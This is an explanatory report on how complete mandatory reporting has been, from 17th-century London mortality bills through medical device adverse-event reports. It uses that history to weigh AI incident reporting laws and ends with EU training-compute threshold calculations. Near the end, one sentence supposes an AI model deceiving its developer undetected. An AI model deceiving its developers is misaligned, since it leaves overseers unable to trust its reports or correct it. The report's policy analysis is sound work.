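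8,288 × 421 / 410 ≈ 8,500

Deaths in childbirth, which he thought the clerks recorded more carefully, had risen to 226. The same sum then gives a much larger answer:

8,288 × 226 / 112 ≈ 16,700

One result is almost twice the other. Graunt settled on about 11,500, which also brought christenings closer to their earlier ratio to burials. By that estimate, the Bills had recorded roughly half that number.

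Graunt gave three reasons for the gap. Many parents had come to reject infant baptism. Some ministers refused to baptise the children of parents they thought unworthy, so those parents went to other ministers, who had no authority to enter the name in the register. Registration also cost a small fee. An entry could prove when an heir came of age or which parish owed a poor child relief. Graunt thought it perverse of parents to give that up, but they had to pay the fee years before they could benefit.

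### The 1836 act and its local registrars

The problem of counting christenings instead of births lasted until the state began to register births. Parliament passed the Births and Deaths Registration Act in 1836, 174 years after Graunt's book, and registration began in England and Wales on 1 July 1837. By then the old Bills had deteriorated, as London outgrew their boundaries and parishes stopped sending returns. *Patterns of smallpox mortality in London, England, over three centuries* reports 34 smallpox deaths in the Bills for 1842 and 357 in the new returns. Part of the difference arose because the new returns covered a larger area, but they also included people of every religion and deaths without a recorded burial.

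*The Registration Act*, a summary published in The Spectator in August 1836, describes a system headed by a Registrar-General in London. The local boards that ran poor relief appointed district registrars under him, and each registrar had to find out about every birth and death in his district. He received 2s 6d from the local poor-rate, a property tax, for each of his first twenty entries and a shilling for each one after that. This reversed the old incentive, because parents who came promptly paid nothing and the registrar lost a fee for any birth he overlooked.

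Deaths had a second safeguard. The registrar gave a free certificate to the undertaker, who passed it to the clergyman at the funeral. A clergyman who buried somebody without one had to notify the registrar within seven days or forfeit £10. Because families could hardly delay a burial, a death they had not reported would probably come to light anyway. Births had no comparable check, and neither do AI incidents, because no law now in force requires a developer to have filed a report before it can do something else.

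The act was less clear about parents. It said that they "may" give notice of a birth within 42 days, and it required them to provide the details only "upon being requested so to do" (quoted in Anglia Research, *The history behind your birth certificate*). The registrar therefore had to act first. Annal (2019), in *1874 Registration of Births*, calls it a myth that registration was voluntary before 1874, though family historians have often inferred this. Annal describes the case of Mary Shaw, a poor woman from Leicestershire who refused to answer a visiting registrar's questions in September 1838 and stood trial for it the following January. The Registrar-General had warned her in a letter that disobeying a statute was an offence even if the statute named no penalty.

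Restrictions on late registration probably made the register less complete. Registering a birth after 42 days cost 7s 6d in fees, and anyone who registered one after six months risked a £50 penalty, unless the birth had happened at sea. These restrictions may have kept out false or badly remembered entries, but they also permanently excluded some genuine births.

*The New Registration Act*, a notice in an English medical journal in October 1836, doubted that the registration system would work well but welcomed the law because "the great thing was to get the legislature to make a commencement". Supporters of today's AI transparency laws make much the same argument.

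### How many births did the register miss?

In the year to June 1839, registrars in England and Wales recorded 410,540 births and 331,007 deaths, according to a review of the *Second Annual Report of the Registrar-General of Births, Deaths, and Marriages*. They recorded more births than in the first year, but the register was so new that better reporting could easily explain the rise.

Indirect estimates suggest that the true number of births in 1841–45 was about 1.094 times the registered number, so roughly 8.6% went unregistered. If the gap was as wide in the year to June 1839, nearly 39,000 babies were missing from that year's total. After 1841–45 the ratio of true to registered births fell steadily, reaching 1.0 by about 1880. These figures are rough and may be too low, especially for the early years. Annal cites, at second hand, an estimate by William Farr, the office's leading statistician,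 that about 5% of births went unregistered between 1837 and 1874. The two estimates are reasonably consistent, since a shortfall that shrank from above 8% to almost nothing would average about half its starting level.

Birth registration in England and Wales took around forty years to become nearly complete, even though every district had a registrar who earned money for each entry.

### Farr's list of causes

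The General Register Office also inherited the confusion over disease names. In 1839, a medical reviewer of the *First Annual Report of the Registrar-General of Births, &c. in England* called the registration of exact causes of death the act's "most important feature" and urged every doctor to help. The office had assigned Farr, who had trained in medicine, to analyse those causes.

Farr complained in that report that a disease often had three or four names and that one name could cover several diseases. He thought a uniform vocabulary mattered as much to his subject as standard weights and measures did to physics. His list separated epidemic and contagious diseases from sporadic ones, which he arranged mostly by the part of the body affected, and put violent deaths in their own group. A clerk in London could then put a local term under the right heading, making it possible to compare towns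 with the countryside. Later statisticians revised the list many times, which created new difficulties.

However, a good list could do little to correct a bad diagnosis. The 1836 act did not require doctors to certify the cause of death, so the registrar often had to write down what a relative told him. His information was not much better than that of the clerks who had relied on the searchers.

### What the 1874 act changed

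The UK's *Births and Deaths Registration Act 1874* addressed several of these weaknesses. It made registration of a birth within 42 days "the duty of the father and mother", and a parent who failed to report a birth faced a penalty of up to 40 shillings. If the parents failed, the duty passed to the occupier of the house, anyone present at the birth and whoever had charge of the child. When someone died in a house, the duty fell first to relatives who had been present or had nursed the person, and they had five days to report the death.

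A doctor who had attended the patient in the final illness now had to sign a certificate of the cause of death, on a printed form that the registrar supplied free. The registrar copied the cause and the doctor's name into the register. This made a named professional responsible for the diagnosis, which addressed the weakness in Graunt's syphilis figures 212 years after he published them. It probably didn't end false reporting, since a family doctor might also want to spare the relatives embarrassment, but wilfully giving a false certificate had become a crime punishable by up to seven years' penal servitude.

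The act also addressed the burial of babies who had lived for a few hours as if they were stillborn, which left both their births and their deaths unrecorded. From 1875 a burial ground could accept a stillborn child only with a doctor's certificate, a signed declaration or a coroner's order. The act also removed the bar on registering births after six months. A birth could now be registered late with a solemn declaration or, after a year, with the Registrar-General's written permission.

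*Reforming birth registration law in England and Wales?*, a work of legal scholarship, dates compulsory birth registration from this act. Annal replies that the number of registered births fell slightly in 1875, when it should have risen if parents had changed their behaviour. One year's figure is weak evidence, since the number of babies also varies, but the indirect estimates show no sudden improvement after 1874 either. Most parents were already registering their children by then, and the legal duty seems to have formalised a habit that local registrars had spent a generation building. The new rules on medical certificates and stillbirths may have improved the data more, although a count of births would not show this.

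Birth certificates were also becoming more useful. The 1874 act let schools and school boards buy a certified copy of an entry for a shilling when they needed to check a child's age for schooling or employment. Registering a birth now had a benefit within a few years, one that Graunt's contemporaries had ignored.

### Paying doctors to report infectious disease

Death records came too late to stop an outbreak. Under the 1874 act, a local health authority could require registrars to send it details of deaths, for a fee of twopence a return and twopence a death, but by the time a patient died, they had often infected other people. Some towns obtained their own powers to make doctors report living patients.

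The Infectious Disease (Notification) Act 1889 turned the reporting of infectious diseases into a general scheme. A doctor who diagnosed a listed disease, such as smallpox, cholera, diphtheria, scarlet fever or typhoid, had to send a certificate to the district's medical officer of health at once. The head of the household had to give notice too. The local authority paid the doctor 2s 6d for each private patient and 1s for each patient seen as part of a public post. Anyone who failed to report a case could be fined up to 40s.

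The fee paid doctors for clerical work that benefited somebody else, which made the duty to report easier to accept. It also rewarded them for reporting doubtful cases, so it may have led to some false alarms as well as fewer omissions.

The act applied in London straight away. Elsewhere, each local authority could choose whether to adopt it, until an 1899 act made it compulsory throughout England and Wales. National coverage therefore took ten years, much less time than for births. But a national total for the 1890s would have grown as more towns joined, even if the number of cases had not. The number of reported AI incidents in the United States could rise for the same reason in 2027, when the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

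### Admission by examination in the United States

In the United States the states ran registration, so the federal government could not impose a system. Instead it created "registration areas", groups of states whose records were good enough for national statistics, and let other states join once their records met the standard. The area for deaths dates from 1900 and the area for births from 1915, according to a statistical volume from the CDC, the US public health agency. Federal officials also promoted model laws and standard forms, which had to serve both statisticians and people who needed their own records, according to another CDC history.

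To join the death- or birth-registration area, a state needed an adequate registration law and had to show that it was registering at least 90% of events. Many places found this standard hard to meet. In one town, examiners checked 95 children and found that the authorities had recorded only 17 of their births. The death-registration area started with ten states and the District of Columbia, which held about 40% of the population. Around 1919, the birth-registration area covered twenty states and the District, with a little over half of the population. The last of the 48 states entered both areas in 1933, 33 years after the death-registration area began and 18 years after the birth-registration area did.

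Until then, a "national" death rate covered a changing group of states, so comparing the rates for 1905 and 1925 would partly measure which states had joined.

Admission did not guarantee that a state met the standard. Federal statisticians later acknowledged that the early tests were subject to considerable error, and Lohr (2025), in *Vital Statistics During the 1918 Influenza Pandemic*, thinks it quite likely that some of the admitted states were missing more than 10% of their deaths. The pandemic had exposed how weak the figures were, and as late as 1936 a statistician quoted by Lohr still called finding new ways to test completeness one of the field's most vital problems.

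### The 1940 test

The 1940 census offered a better test of birth registration, since enumerators were going to visit every household anyway. They filled in a special card for each infant born in the four months before census day. The Census Bureau then looked for a birth certificate to match each card and each registered infant death, and used the share with a certificate to estimate how complete birth registration was.

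A comparison of the census with the birth register found that 92.5% of births nationally had been registered, seven years after every state had supposedly passed 90%. American registrars reported 2,360,339 births in 1940, according to *1941 vital statistics* (2013), a reposted account from the period. If the 92.5% rate held for the whole year, there were about 2.55 million births, of which some 190,000 went unregistered. The comparison would miss any baby absent from both the census and the register.

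The completeness of birth registration varied widely between places and groups. At the extreme, 15–25% of African American births in southern states went unregistered, according to Eriksson, Niemesh and Thomasson (2018), who used census records to rebuild the figures for 1915–1940. They note that missing births made infant mortality look worse than it was. If 60 of every 1,000 babies in a county die, and the registrar records every death but only 800 of the births, the published rate will be 60 in 800, or 75 per 1,000, which is 25% too high. A rate of AI incidents per hour of use would also be too high if developers reported every incident but undercounted the hours.

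In the same year, defence industries were hiring and applicants needed proof of age and citizenship, which gave Americans a strong practical reason to have a birth certificate. *1940 vital statistics* (2013), another reposted account, describes city and state offices as "virtually swamped" with requests. Many of those applicants were born before their state had joined the registration area, and their parents would have had little reason to expect that a child would later need a birth record to get a job.

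### How many of the world's deaths are counted now?

Most countries have long had registration laws, but most deaths still don't produce usable data. About 61 million people died in 2023, according to the World Health Organization's *World Health Statistics 2026*. Governments reported a cause to the WHO for about 21 million of those deaths, roughly a third. About 15 million had a cause with a detailed code from the International Classification of Diseases. After the WHO excluded vague or ill-defined causes, about 12 million remained, or one death in five. The figures do not show how many other deaths were registered without a cause.

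Nearly a third of countries have never reported causes of death to the WHO, according to its *Global health gains face threat of reversal* (2026). Only a third meet the WHO's standard for high-quality mortality data, and at the end of 2025 just 18% were reporting deaths within a year.

These figures look worse than those WHO published nine years earlier. *World Health Statistics 2017* (2017) counted 27 million deaths with a recorded cause out of 56 million in 2015, or almost half. The drop may reflect differences in reporting rather than a collapse in registration. The older figure covers deaths "registered" with a cause, while the newer one covers deaths "reported to WHO", and with so few countries reporting promptly, some records for 2023 may not have arrived. In an encouraging case from the 2017 report, Iran increased the share of deaths recorded with a detailed cause from 5% in 1999 to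 90% in less than two decades.

Where reports are missing, statisticians still compare total deaths with the number expected, roughly as Graunt did with the plague. For 2020 to 2023, the WHO estimates 22.1 million more deaths than expected, while countries reported 7.0 million deaths from COVID-19. The difference includes COVID-19 deaths that nobody recorded as such and deaths that occurred because hospitals were overwhelmed. The ratio of excess deaths to reported COVID-19 deaths rose sharply over the period, and the WHO attributes the later part of the rise largely to under-reporting as countries tested fewer people.

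## How complete are mandatory health reports now?

Doctors in the United States are legally required to report dozens of infectious diseases to the health authorities, but often don't. *Completeness of notifiable infectious disease reporting in the United States* (Doyle, Glynn and Groseclose, 2002) reviewed 33 studies from 1970 to 1999 that measured the share of cases reported. That share ranged from 9% to 99% and depended most strongly on the disease. It averaged 79% for AIDS, sexually transmitted infections and tuberculosis as a group, and 49% for all other diseases.

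Health departments often have dedicated programmes for the diseases in the first group, with staff who look for cases, and this probably explains some of the difference. Severity seems to matter too. *Infectious Disease Underreporting Is Predicted by Country-Level Preparedness, Politics, and Pathogen Severity*, a newer review based on a search for studies on 84 pathogens, links under-reporting to all three factors in its title.

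A stigmatized disease can still be reported well. Rosenblum and Buehler's *The Completeness of AIDS Case Reporting, 1988* found high completeness at six American sites, in every major demographic group and every category of HIV exposure. Few diagnoses carried more stigma at the time. Families in Graunt's London could bribe the searcher to hide a death from syphilis, but families in 1988 had much less influence over a report from a hospital or clinic.

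### The same reports can be 6% or 86% complete

These percentages depend on which cases researchers use as the denominator. CDC's *Lesson 5*, a training text on disease surveillance, uses American data from the 1970s to follow 100 people infected with *Shigella*, a bacterium that causes diarrhoea. Of these, 76 fell ill and 28 saw a doctor. Doctors took cultures from nine of those 28, seven were positive, and the local health department received six reports.

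Reports covered 86% of positive tests (6 of 7), 21% of patients who saw a doctor (6 of 28), and 6% of infections (6 of 100). Stricter enforcement of the reporting law could have added only one case, because the other 93 infected people never had a positive test to report. The CDC text also suggests that reporting of rare, grave diseases such as rabies and botulism might approach 100%, but that figure counts only diagnosed cases.

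The estimate of how many cases should have been reported can also be wrong. *Completeness of Neisseria meningitidis reporting in New York City, 1989–2010* (Arakaki, Ngai and Weiss, 2016) compared reports of a dangerous bacterial infection with hospital discharge records and estimated that reporting was 41% complete. When the researchers checked medical charts for the last three years of the study period, they found reason to doubt a third of the hospital records. If many of those patients never had the disease, the true figure would be higher.

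State discretion also weakens national totals. Each state chooses which diseases its doctors and laboratories must report, and passes its data to the CDC voluntarily, according to *Endemic, Notifiable Bioterrorism-Related Diseases, United States, 1992–1999*. A disease can therefore be on the national list without being legally reportable in every state.

### When laboratories and doctors have the same duty

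Indiana requires both doctors and laboratories to report each case of a listed disease, so their reporting can be compared. *Completeness and timeliness of notifiable disease reporting* (Dixon, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined 13,269 reports on seven diseases that the health department in Indianapolis received between 2010 and 2012. The reports covered 9,034 cases. Laboratories reported 84.4% of the known cases, while doctors and other care providers reported 19.1%. Laboratory reports arrived an average of 2.2 days after the test, and provider reports an average of 10.5 days after.

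Hepatitis B makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is. Providers reported only 0.5% of the 3,718 hepatitis B cases, perhaps because many were chronic infections that they considered a low priority. The researchers also collected hepatitis B reports for two years but chlamydia reports for only three months, so hepatitis B had disproportionate weight in the total. Without hepatitis B, the reporting rates would be about 74% for laboratories and 32% for providers.

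Automation may have mattered more than the laboratory test. An electronic network that already delivered test results to doctors also sent reports to the health department, so hardly anyone had to remember to file. These reports covered 74.7% of cases. Reports that laboratory staff faxed covered only 11.1%, fewer than the providers reported, though some laboratories had little reason to fax a case that the network had already reported.

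The automatic reports were quicker but often lacked information about the patient. Providers gave the patient's ethnicity in 56% of cases, while laboratories almost never did. Providers were also more likely to include a street address, which an investigator needs to find the patient. The department knew of 1,410 cases only from providers or its own clinics, because no laboratory had reported them. The denominator leaves out cases that were neither reported nor treated in a public clinic, so both sources were probably less complete than measured.

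North Carolina had less encouraging results when it extended its reporting duty to laboratories in September 1998. *Completeness of Communicable Disease Reporting, North Carolina, USA, 1995–1997 and 2000–2006* (Sickbert-Bennett, Weber and colleagues, 2011) searched the state's records for patients whom hospitals had given the diagnostic code for a reportable disease. The share of these patients who had been reported rose after the change, but only to about 10%.

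Estimated completeness was below 50% for 49 of 53 diseases. The high estimates for the other four are doubtful because the state had received no reports of those diseases from these hospitals, and the figures came from a statistical adjustment that draws on the results for similar diseases. Among diseases with a substantial number of cases, salmonella infection had the most complete reporting, at 44.8%.

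Some of the low figures reflect incorrect hospital codes. Hospitals coded nine cases as smallpox, a disease that no longer existed. The state had reports for 100 of the 1,439 patients coded with tuberculosis, or 7%. But a separate check of medical records found that only 29% of tuberculosis codes were correct. If that share applied here and all 100 reported cases were genuine, about 417 of the patients had tuberculosis and about 24% of those were reported. That is still far below the 79% average that Doyle and colleagues found for the group of diseases that includes tuberculosis.

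Sickbert-Bennett and colleagues noticed that diseases with a simple laboratory definition tended to be reported more completely. A *Salmonella* case requires a positive stool culture and a matching illness, while toxic shock syndrome, for which reporting was 3.2% complete, requires a doctor to recognise at least four symptoms. But reporting was 18.2% complete for *Shigella*, which a stool culture also identifies, and only 3.3% complete for hepatitis A, which a blood test identifies. Requiring laboratories to report seems to help most when results go to the authorities without further effort.

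### Deaths with the wrong cause

Death records still often give the wrong cause, as London's Bills of Mortality did. Researchers usually check death certificates against autopsies, but doctors tend to order autopsies for puzzling or suspicious deaths, whose certificates may be less accurate than most. McComish, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Misclassification of causes of death among a small all-autopsied group*, avoided this problem by studying former nuclear workers who had volunteered for a research programme that autopsies all its participants.

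The study compared 268 death certificates with full autopsy reports, using the broad chapters of the International Classification of Diseases, such as cancers or diseases of the circulation. The certificate gave the right chapter in 74.6% of cases. The match was 86.8% when the person completing the certificate had used the autopsy findings and 64.0% when they had not. The higher figure is unsurprising because the autopsy was also the standard for judging the certificate. The lower figure is probably a better guide to ordinary deaths, few of which lead to an autopsy, although nearly all the workers studied were white men.

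Error rates varied much by cause. Of the certificates that named a cancer, 90% were right, compared with 38.5% of those that named a respiratory disease. Some errors cancelled out in the totals. The certificates attributed 80 deaths to cancer and the autopsies 83, although they agreed on only 72 deaths. For respiratory disease, the certificates gave 26 deaths and the autopsies 19, so the published total would have been 37% too high. These certificates were therefore quite safe to use for counting cancer deaths, but not for studying respiratory disease.

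The results are worse for very old patients, who often have several diseases at once. *Accuracy of Death Certificates and Assessment of Factors for Misclassification* covers 450 autopsies at a Japanese geriatric hospital. The cause of death on the certificate matched the pathologist's finding in 48% of cases. Agreement was 81% for cancer and 9% for pneumonia.

A wider review from 2003, cited in *Assessing quality of medical death certification*, covered 53 autopsy series and found a median error rate of 23.5%, ranging from 4.1% to 49.8%. After adjustment for differences between the studies, the rate fell by about a fifth per decade. Autopsies cannot identify every disease, so some researchers use medical records as the standard instead.

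### Drug side effects and the 94% figure

The best-known figure for under-reporting in medicine comes from a 2006 review by Hazell and Shakir. They compared reports of suspected drug side effects with the number that hospitals and general practices had found through monitoring, and estimated that 94% went unreported, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*.

The 94% figure describes spontaneous reporting, in which a doctor, nurse or pharmacist suspects a reaction and decides to write to the authorities. In the United States, reporting is voluntary for health professionals and patients but mandatory for manufacturers, as *A Feasibility Assessment of the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System* explains. The figure therefore doesn't measure the share of events that companies conceal. Measuring that would require comparing the complaints in a manufacturer's files with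 the reports it had filed.

However, mandatory reports depend partly on voluntary ones. A manufacturer can report only the reactions it hears about, so it may comply fully and still miss most of the harm because doctors did not contact it.

Rates of voluntary reporting can also vary widely for similar reactions. Over six years, Canada's monitoring programme received reports of 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. An Australian study found reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs. Those patients were all at one centre, which may have had unusually committed staff, but the result suggests that doctors can report most serious reactions even though they have to judge whether a drug was responsible.

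### How promptly device manufacturers report on their own products

Medical device manufacturers are in a similar position to AI developers because the law requires them to report on their own products. In the United States, a manufacturer must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would likely do so if it happened again. Some urgent cases are due within five working days. Limits elsewhere are often shorter. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting* lists limits of 10 days for a death and 15 for most other serious incidents in the European Union, and 24 hours for a death in China.

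BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* summarises a 2025 analysis in The BMJ of 4.4 million manufacturer reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. Manufacturers filed 71% of the reports on time and 13.6% late, including about 403,000 that arrived after more than six months. The other 15.5% had missing or invalid dates.

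BMJ Group opens its announcement by stating that "over 1.2 million" reports missed the deadline. That total includes the 685,094 reports with unusable dates, some of which may have been on time. About 600,000 were demonstrably late. Among reports with usable dates, 84% were on time, but this figure depends on manufacturers honestly stating when they learned of each event.

Three manufacturers filed 54.8% of the late reports, according to Medical Device Network. BD, one of the companies with the most late reports, told MedTech Dive that its late reports came from its own review of two million old service records after an inspection in March 2020. If so, some reports were late because BD found events it had previously overlooked, and a regulator that judged companies only by their share of late reports would penalize them for such reviews.

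The BMJ analysis covered only reports that arrived, so it measured timeliness, not completeness. According to MedTech Dive, journalists at the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and ProPublica found that Philips had accumulated thousands of reports about its breathing machines before it notified the FDA. Philips recalled more than 15 million machines and ventilators in 2021. A high on-time rate across the database would not have revealed that these reports were missing.

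Manufacturers also depend on what hospitals tell them. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled survey results and found that about 45% of health professionals had encountered a device-related adverse event and about 17% had ever reported one. The two figures come from partly different sets of surveys with widely varying results, so dividing one by the other would not give a reliable reporting rate.

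### Reports about AI-enabled medical devices

The FDA uses the same database for devices that contain AI. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 823 such devices to 943 reports between 2010 and 2023. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a home blood-glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of those reports. The researchers warn against concluding that these products are dangerous, because their makers may be more diligent about reporting or more people may use them. The database does not record how often anyone uses a device.

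Many reports on AI-enabled devices lack basic facts, and they lack them more often than reports on devices in general. The date of the event was missing from 32% of them, compared with 22% for all devices, and 73% did not include whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for all devices. None of the 943 reports included the event's location.

The categories were unreliable too. Only two reports were classified as deaths, both involving the glucose monitor. In one, a family member later clarified that the death was unrelated to the device. In the other, nothing indicated that the device was involved. Two reports about a patient-monitoring system were classified as malfunctions, although the system had failed to send emergency alerts and another such failure could kill someone.

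Most AI-enabled devices do not appear in the reports. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) searched for 903 devices in the FDA database and in safety notices from 18 European countries, and found nothing on 826 of them. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices, and 22 of those had no entry in either source, so a regulator who relied on these sources would have had no warning of about half the recalls. The missing entries do not prove that companies broke the law, since a company may discover a defect and recall a device before it harms anyone. The researchers also searched by product name, which could miss some reports.

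Some AI failures do not fit a form designed for individual events. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease, when only 30 of them have it. No single result is clearly a malfunction, because an 80% chance allows for some patients without the disease. The fault appears only when someone compares all the predictions with the outcomes.

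The same applies to a device that makes more errors for one ethnic group or becomes less accurate because hospitals start using it on different patients. The researchers propose that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates about such changes. The incident reports required by California, New York and Illinois also describe particular events, so they could miss a gradual decline in a model's performance.

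Even when a report concerns an AI-enabled device, the AI may not have caused the problem. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. At least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The others may involve faults in cables or batteries, as well as AI errors that whoever filed the report did not recognise.

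One of the devices was the TruDi system, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received eight reports about it in the roughly three years before the maker added AI, and has received at least 100 since. Two patients who had strokes have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. The system's owner, Integra LifeSciences, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the AI to any injury. The increase deserves investigation, but the reports do not include the number of operations before and after the change.

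Hospital staff may not know when an AI tool has made a mistake, and they cannot report mistakes they do not recognise, even when reporting is mandatory. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance. In the previous year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. The sample is small and may overrepresent people with an interest in the subject.

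### Do causation and blame explain the gaps?

These differences may arise because people report well when a laboratory result prompts them, but badly when they have to judge what caused an event or might be blamed for it. The Indiana results support the explanation about laboratory results, though North Carolina's experience shows that a legal duty on laboratories is not enough to ensure good reporting. The evidence that judging causes or fearing blame reduces reporting is mixed.

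Providers in Indianapolis reported only 44% of known chlamydia cases, even though doctors do not risk blame for a patient's infection and a test usually settles the diagnosis. Inconvenience may explain much of the underreporting. *Adverse drug reaction reporting by community pharmacists in the Greater Accra Region* surveyed 210 pharmacists in Ghana about why side effects went unreported. About 66% mentioned a lack of forms and 43% a heavy workload, while only 26% mentioned uncertainty about the cause and 25% fear of legal consequences. People may prefer to cite missing forms than to admit fear, but the practical obstacles are probably real, and they would be easier to remove.

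The device data give mixed evidence on whether fear of blame delays reports. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those about high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% for low-risk devices. Fear of blame could explain this difference, but so could longer investigations of complicated products. Manufacturers filed about 7% of death reports demonstrably late, compared with 14% of malfunction reports, even though a death should expose them to more blame.

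Uncertainty about causation can also lead to too many reports. Babic and colleagues describe a heart-scan analysis that wrongly gave a patient a negative result. The company, HeartFlow, reported an injury and, after investigating, attributed the error to an analyst rather than the software. The researchers note that such ambiguity might be expected to discourage reporting, but they could examine only filed reports, so they could not tell how often it had led companies not to file.

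A proper test of the blame explanation would need an independent list of events that a manufacturer knew about. The Philips investigation comes closest, and it suggests that a company may withhold damaging information, but it covers only one company, which journalists investigated after a huge recall. The case for automatic reporting is stronger, though it would be hard to apply to many AI incidents because no routine test detects when a model has deceived its developer.

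## How is training compute measured, and how large are the errors?

A developer can calculate training compute either from the chips used or from the size of the model and the amount of training data. With good records, the two methods give fairly similar answers. The larger disagreements are about which computations to count.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, explains both methods. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) contain the same formulas. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement of the AI Act on them.

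### Calculating from the chips

The hardware-based method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of FLOP/s that a chip could perform in ideal conditions. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips reach. They lose time waiting for data to move through memory or for an earlier calculation to finish, so utilisation is typically between 20% and 60% when developers train language models. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s each would take about 29 days to perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold.

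Peak speed depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. For the H100, a widely used AI chip, NVIDIA gives a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s with a 16-bit format and 1,979 trillion with an 8-bit format. Using the wrong figure would roughly double or halve the compute estimate.

The hardware-based method counts all the computation the chips did, however unusual the training technique. But it cannot separate two jobs that share a chip, and it misses work done on other companies' machines, such as when a developer pays to use a rival's model online.

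### Calculating from the model and its data

The parameter-based method needs only two numbers:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's internal numbers, or weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that each parameter requires for each token. When the model makes a prediction (the forward pass), each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The software then works backwards through the model to find out how to change each parameter to reduce the error (the backward pass). This takes about twice as much work, which adds four operations.

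The formula counts only active parameters because some models, known as mixtures of experts, use just some of their parameters for each token. If a model has 400 billion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, counting all 400 billion would overstate its compute eightfold.

The formula also leaves out some of the computation in attention, the mechanism that relates each token to others in the same text. That computation grows with the length of the text, so the formula is less accurate for models trained mostly on very long documents.

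With this method, a developer can work out how much compute each stage of training took. However, for anyone else to check the answer, the developer has to reveal the model's design and the amount of training data, which companies often consider more sensitive than information about their chips.

### Llama 3.1 405B both ways

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in 2024, for outsiders to use both methods. The model has 405 billion parameters, all of them active. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to *Llama 3.1*, a page of technical notes. The parameter-based formula gives:

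6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Erben and colleagues report that a more detailed calculation, which allows for attention, gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, so the simple formula is only about 6% too low. Most of the training used texts of about 8,000 tokens, and only about 5% used texts of 131,000. NVIDIA's own figure for this model is 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for a text of 8,192 tokens, which would come to about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP over 15.6 trillion tokens, close to the detailed calculation.

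For the hardware-based estimate, Meta's model card, which appears on Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page, gives 30.84 million hours on H100 chips. Meta's technical paper reports utilisation of 38–43% with 16-bit numbers. At 40%, the calculation is:

30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion FLOP/s × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The hardware-based estimate is 16% above the result of the simple formula and 8% above that of the detailed calculation. Some of the gap may come from hours when the chips were idle after a failure. Meta reported that its cluster was doing useful training for more than 90% of one 54-day period. If 10% of the 30.84 million hours were idle, the estimate would fall to just under 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

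Misreading the same model card could cause a larger error. The card also gives a total of 39.3 million hours for all three sizes of Llama 3.1. Using that total for the largest model alone would give 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP, 38% above the detailed calculation.

### What a 30% margin means near the threshold

The European Commission lets developers use any method as long as they judge the result to be accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. If Meta had reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the true value could be from 2.7 to 4.9 × 10^25. All the careful estimates above fall within that range, so the margin seems wide enough for a developer with its own records. Meta would have to notify the Commission wherever the true value fell in that range, because the whole range is well above 10^25.

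For a model close to the threshold, the 30% margin of error matters much more. A developer can be confident that its model is below 10^25 FLOP only if its estimate is under about 7.7 × 10^24, because adding 30% to that gives 10^25. It can be confident that the model is above the threshold only if its estimate exceeds about 1.43 × 10^25. If the estimate falls between those figures, the model could be on either side of the threshold.

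The duty to notify depends on the estimate, not on the range around it. A developer whose model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could estimate 9.5 × 10^24, which is within the permitted margin, and not have to notify the Commission. It would still have to monitor the model's compute in case later training pushed the estimate over the threshold.

Developers that notify the Commission should give the amount to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how they estimated it. With a 30% margin of error, the true amount could be anywhere from 1.6 to 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines also call for developers to document the uncertainty, but do not list it among the contents of the notification. A statistician would want it included, because a model reported at 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP could easily have used more compute than one reported at 2.3 × 10^25.

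### How far apart can estimates be?

Llama 3.1 405B may be an unusually easy case. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough information. The estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so some pairs were probably much further apart.

The study recommends that developers report both estimates and use their geometric mean, the square root of their product, to decide whether a model is above the threshold. If the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, each differs from the mean by a factor of about 1.18. The study's annex, however, recommends the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower estimate. If one method gave 7 × 10^24 FLOP and the other 1.5 × 10^25, the geometric mean would be just above the 10^25 threshold, but the harmonic mean would be below it, at 9.5 × 10^24. The Commission's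 guidelines do not require two estimates, so a developer may choose one method.

Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two methods agreed to within a factor of two, even when researchers had to guess some of the inputs. But both methods could still be wrong if they rely on the same mistaken assumption.

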